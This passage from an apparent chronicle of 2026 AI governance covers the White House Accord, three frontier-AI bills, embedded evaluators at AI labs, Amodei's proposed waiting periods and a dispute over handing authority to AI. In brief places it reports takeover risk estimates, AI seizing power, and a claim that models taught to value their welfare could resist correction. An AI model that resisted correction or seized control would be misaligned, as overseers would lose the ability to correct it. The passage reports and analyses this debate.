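Some opponents ignored the argument and asked who was behind it. Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said in his original posts that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt".

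Coxon's use of a publicist is only a minor concern, since someone whose posts have had 100 million views will get more interview requests than one person can handle, and campaigners of every kind use professionals. It would matter more who paid the firm and whether it was working with Coxon before he resigned. Even a carefully planned announcement could be sincere, and Hubinger and Marks's agreement with it did not depend on a publicist.

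Johnston made the same accusation against the other side. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Attacks of every type rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

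Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the administration. Johnston names the super PAC Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the "All-In" podcast, the White House and two other political groups. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the warnings are industry hype.

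His evidence is much stronger on who took part than on whether they had a plan. He chose accounts because they made these attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. A sudden rise would also be likely if many people independently disliked a widely read post. One of his nine types, the argument that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, is an ordinary policy view. Karpf favours something similar when he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, on using the agency's existing powers against AI companies.

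| Claim | What supports it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigned before his shares vested | His interview with Axios | His own account, with no sign that anyone has disputed it |
| A public relations firm booked his interviews | Pirate Wires' report | Alleged, and would not show who was behind the resignation |
| Someone orchestrated his resignation | Sacks's suggestion | Alleged |
| Accounts tied to industry and the White House promoted attacks on AI safety | Public posts that Johnston collected | Documented for the accounts he studied |
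| Those accounts coordinated with one another | Shared ties and similar timing | Inferred |

Proving coordination on either side would require messages, payments or shared drafts. Johnston says any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, and since he is a campaigner himself, that applies to his own report too.

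## Late September to December 2026: government commitments and the argument over who decides

President Trump signed a safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026, the same month he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Amodei and Musk, who wanted companies to slow down, at the same meeting as Zuckerberg and Huang, who did not. By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

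### The White House Accord

The agreement's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Its main commitments are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies also promised protections against unauthorized access by AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

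The Accord has no legal force, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it leaves open the possibility of later legislation. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will presumably pay the auditors themselves, an arrangement Karpf compared to Enron's.

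Trump could sign the Accord without changing his mind about the danger, because it neither slows development nor creates a regulator with legal powers, the two things Sacks and Huang had objected to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump used the same occasion to support building data centres quickly.

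He also had a political reason to be seen acting. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was promising to make AI regulation a priority if his party won. The companies also needed to reassure the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended. The result is closer to what Zuckerberg wanted in September than to what Amodei wanted, because each company stays in charge of its own safety.

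The administration did take one step towards the international coordination Amodei had asked for. During the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it will give the two governments practice in telling each other when something goes wrong, which could help if they ever negotiate a slowdown.

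### Three bills in Congress

Earlier in the year, the main House proposal would have weakened state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In July Obernolte introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

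Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and it would no longer override stronger state laws. Its two new rivals would not override them either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

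| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |
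| Limits on the pace of development | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed | The regulator can require them |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, a rule that would clearly have benefited Hugging Face in July.

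Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Before July 2028, the government would mainly have emergency orders to halt a model. These could be useful, but an official who can only order a complete shutdown may hesitate until the danger is undeniable.

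The MONITOR Act is a smaller change than it looks. Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, something like Sacks's "DMV for AI" already exists, and a law could at least set out how companies get permission and let them appeal. That matters particularly to Anthropic, after a judge found that the government had illegally punished it for criticism.

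Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of them with a Republican backer.

### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, where companies train the most capable models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according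 to Al Jazeera.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators were the one part of Amodei's September plan that a company could carry out alone. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators got less access and more limited rights to publish. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by the end of November the outsiders also included SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

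OpenAI followed in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope could matter more than the redactions. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack in the summer, it excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

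These arrangements give outsiders much better information than they had a year earlier, but no power to stop anything. They also depend heavily on METR, a small non-profit that now has people at both companies. Few other organisations have the experience to replace METR if it misjudges a danger or if one of the companies ends its agreement.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

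1. Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
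5. The government would control the pace of frontier development, for example by blocking models that reach a certain capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second principle fixes a gap in Amodei's June proposals, which covered only a model's deployment. The essay is much stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices, which Hashim had argued in October might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Amodei now wanted licensed testers and a direct power to block models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Either the criticism or the election seems to have changed Anthropic's position. But in June, too, Anthropic's public proposals were stricter than its private draft,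 so what it asks for while a bill is being negotiated will be better evidence of its position than an essay.

#### What Anthropic did itself

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Some news reports treated the two decisions as one.

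Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the senior people who build its models. It also adopted a shorter version of its proposed waiting period. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training ends before using a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models. Amodei called this an experiment.

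A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Nobody outside the company can tell from the essay, but this is the sort of thing METR's embedded staff could check.

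ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, based on its valuation after its first day of trading. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would do much damage. The rise may also have had other causes. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. Amodei couldn't have known how the market would react, so the delay is still some evidence of sincerity, though weaker than if it had cost shareholders money.

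#### How much time does it buy?

In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research on better methods continues in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements.

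The waiting period does more because it slows the research itself. Companies build each new model with the help of a slightly older one, so the new model arrives later, and so does the one after it. The table gives the estimated delays if companies applied the wait to every improvement. Its last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

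| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland gives the middle two columns as ranges for a 60- to 90-day wait, so the split between the bottom two rows is approximate. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. That model failed to predict METR's November finding, and its estimates are not reliable to the day.

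Even so, the estimates are a problem for Amodei, who in September wanted "an extra year or two". At the rate Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since each extra day of waiting seems to gain less time than the last. A law based on his proposal could require a wait that long, because an agency could lengthen it substantially, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short to gain a year.

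The figure of two or three days refers to the whole field's timetable, which makes it less damning than it sounds. Amodei said the training delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal. If the extra six weeks prevent a theft, they will have been worth it even if they barely delay anything else.

#### Those who want more

Lifland supports most of the five principles but thinks many years of slowdown are needed before anyone can align superintelligence with high confidence. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the government seeks an international deal. If China refused, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within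 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to slow down. One method caps the computing power that companies use for AI research, and the other blocks training or release until safety has caught up. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer.

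That is a real advantage over a cap. But blocking works only if someone can tell when a model is safe enough, and METR's October review of Anthropic gave good reason to doubt that anyone can. Amodei wants a clear administrative process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland replies that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science. Counting chips is much easier than judging safety, and harder for a hostile official to abuse.

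In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and keeping developers liable for harm, but rejects the theory behind Anthropic. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices put pressure on rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which puts pressure on rivals to do the same, and that its standards at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate".

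Others have given up on Anthropic altogether. Days before it went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Amodei had signed the Center's statement on extinction risk in 2023. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Jacob Coxon spoke, according to Nolan.

#### Those who want no slowdown

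The essay gives people who think the danger is imaginary no reason to support a waiting period. In Seoul in October, LeCun had rejected calls for a slowdown, and anyone who agrees with him will see a waiting period as a delay with no benefit.

The objection about China applies less to this plan than to the one in September. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the AI Futures Project is right, a 60- to 90-day wait would reduce that lead by at most about five months. That is a large loss, but it would not put Chinese companies ahead, and Amodei would tighten export controls at the same time.

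Domestic competition is the more immediate difficulty. Constantin notes that a day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If Anthropic waits and Google doesn't, Anthropic falls behind and the technology arrives at about the same time. Amodei would answer that this is why he wants a law, and his critics have not offered much of a reply to that.

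### The row over handing decisions to AI

A different argument began five days before the essay. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also quoted an old product slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

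Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

People in this argument used the same words for three different situations:

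- Delegating a task: someone asks an AI to drive a car or design a drug, and can take the job back.
- Delegating government: people deliberately give AI authority over laws, public money or how others may live.
- Losing control without choosing to: AI seizes power, or people hand over so many tasks that they can no longer understand or reverse the result.

Most of the remarks by Amodei that Mills collected are about tasks. In February he said that people would want to let AI make decisions when lives and safety are at stake. He has also said that AI systems might one day direct research, with humans following their orders, and that democracies may eventually need autonomous weapons if their adversaries use them first. But one remark, from a 2024 essay, is about deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. Amodei described an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources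 according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility and said the choices could be derived from human values.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should not give up legitimate government or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

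#### What they disagreed about

The heads of the companies agreed, at least in public, that governance should not be handed to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the idea "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea", about a gradual handover, at a conference that month. If Mills's sources are right, the real disagreement on this point is between Amodei and some of his own staff. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though they don't always think it would be good.

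The developers also disagreed little about tasks, since they all sell products that take over more and more work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talked about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic, whose customers buy Claude largely because it can work without them.

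Suleyman himself worries about losing control of AI by accident, and on this he criticises Anthropic. In December TechSpot reported that he had called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous", arguing that models told during training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control. Anthropic had recently banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Banning cruelty by users is different from teaching a model to defend its interests, but Suleyman is right that such teaching could make a model resist correction.

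Everyone in the argument feared that people would lose control to AI without choosing to. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. This could happen even if each decision to delegate to AI was sensible. Suppose a hospital lets AI read its scans because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Twenty years later, it may have no radiologist left who could notice if the AI went wrong, although nobody decided to put the AI in charge.

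A promise never to let AI govern does not address this. It is more useful to ask which tasks people should keep even when AI does them better, and the slogans don't cover that. Amodei has named one task he would restrict, building the next generation of AI. Weeks before his essay, Anthropic said that AI was already speeding up its research enough to meet the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company's rule for now is to wait 14 days.
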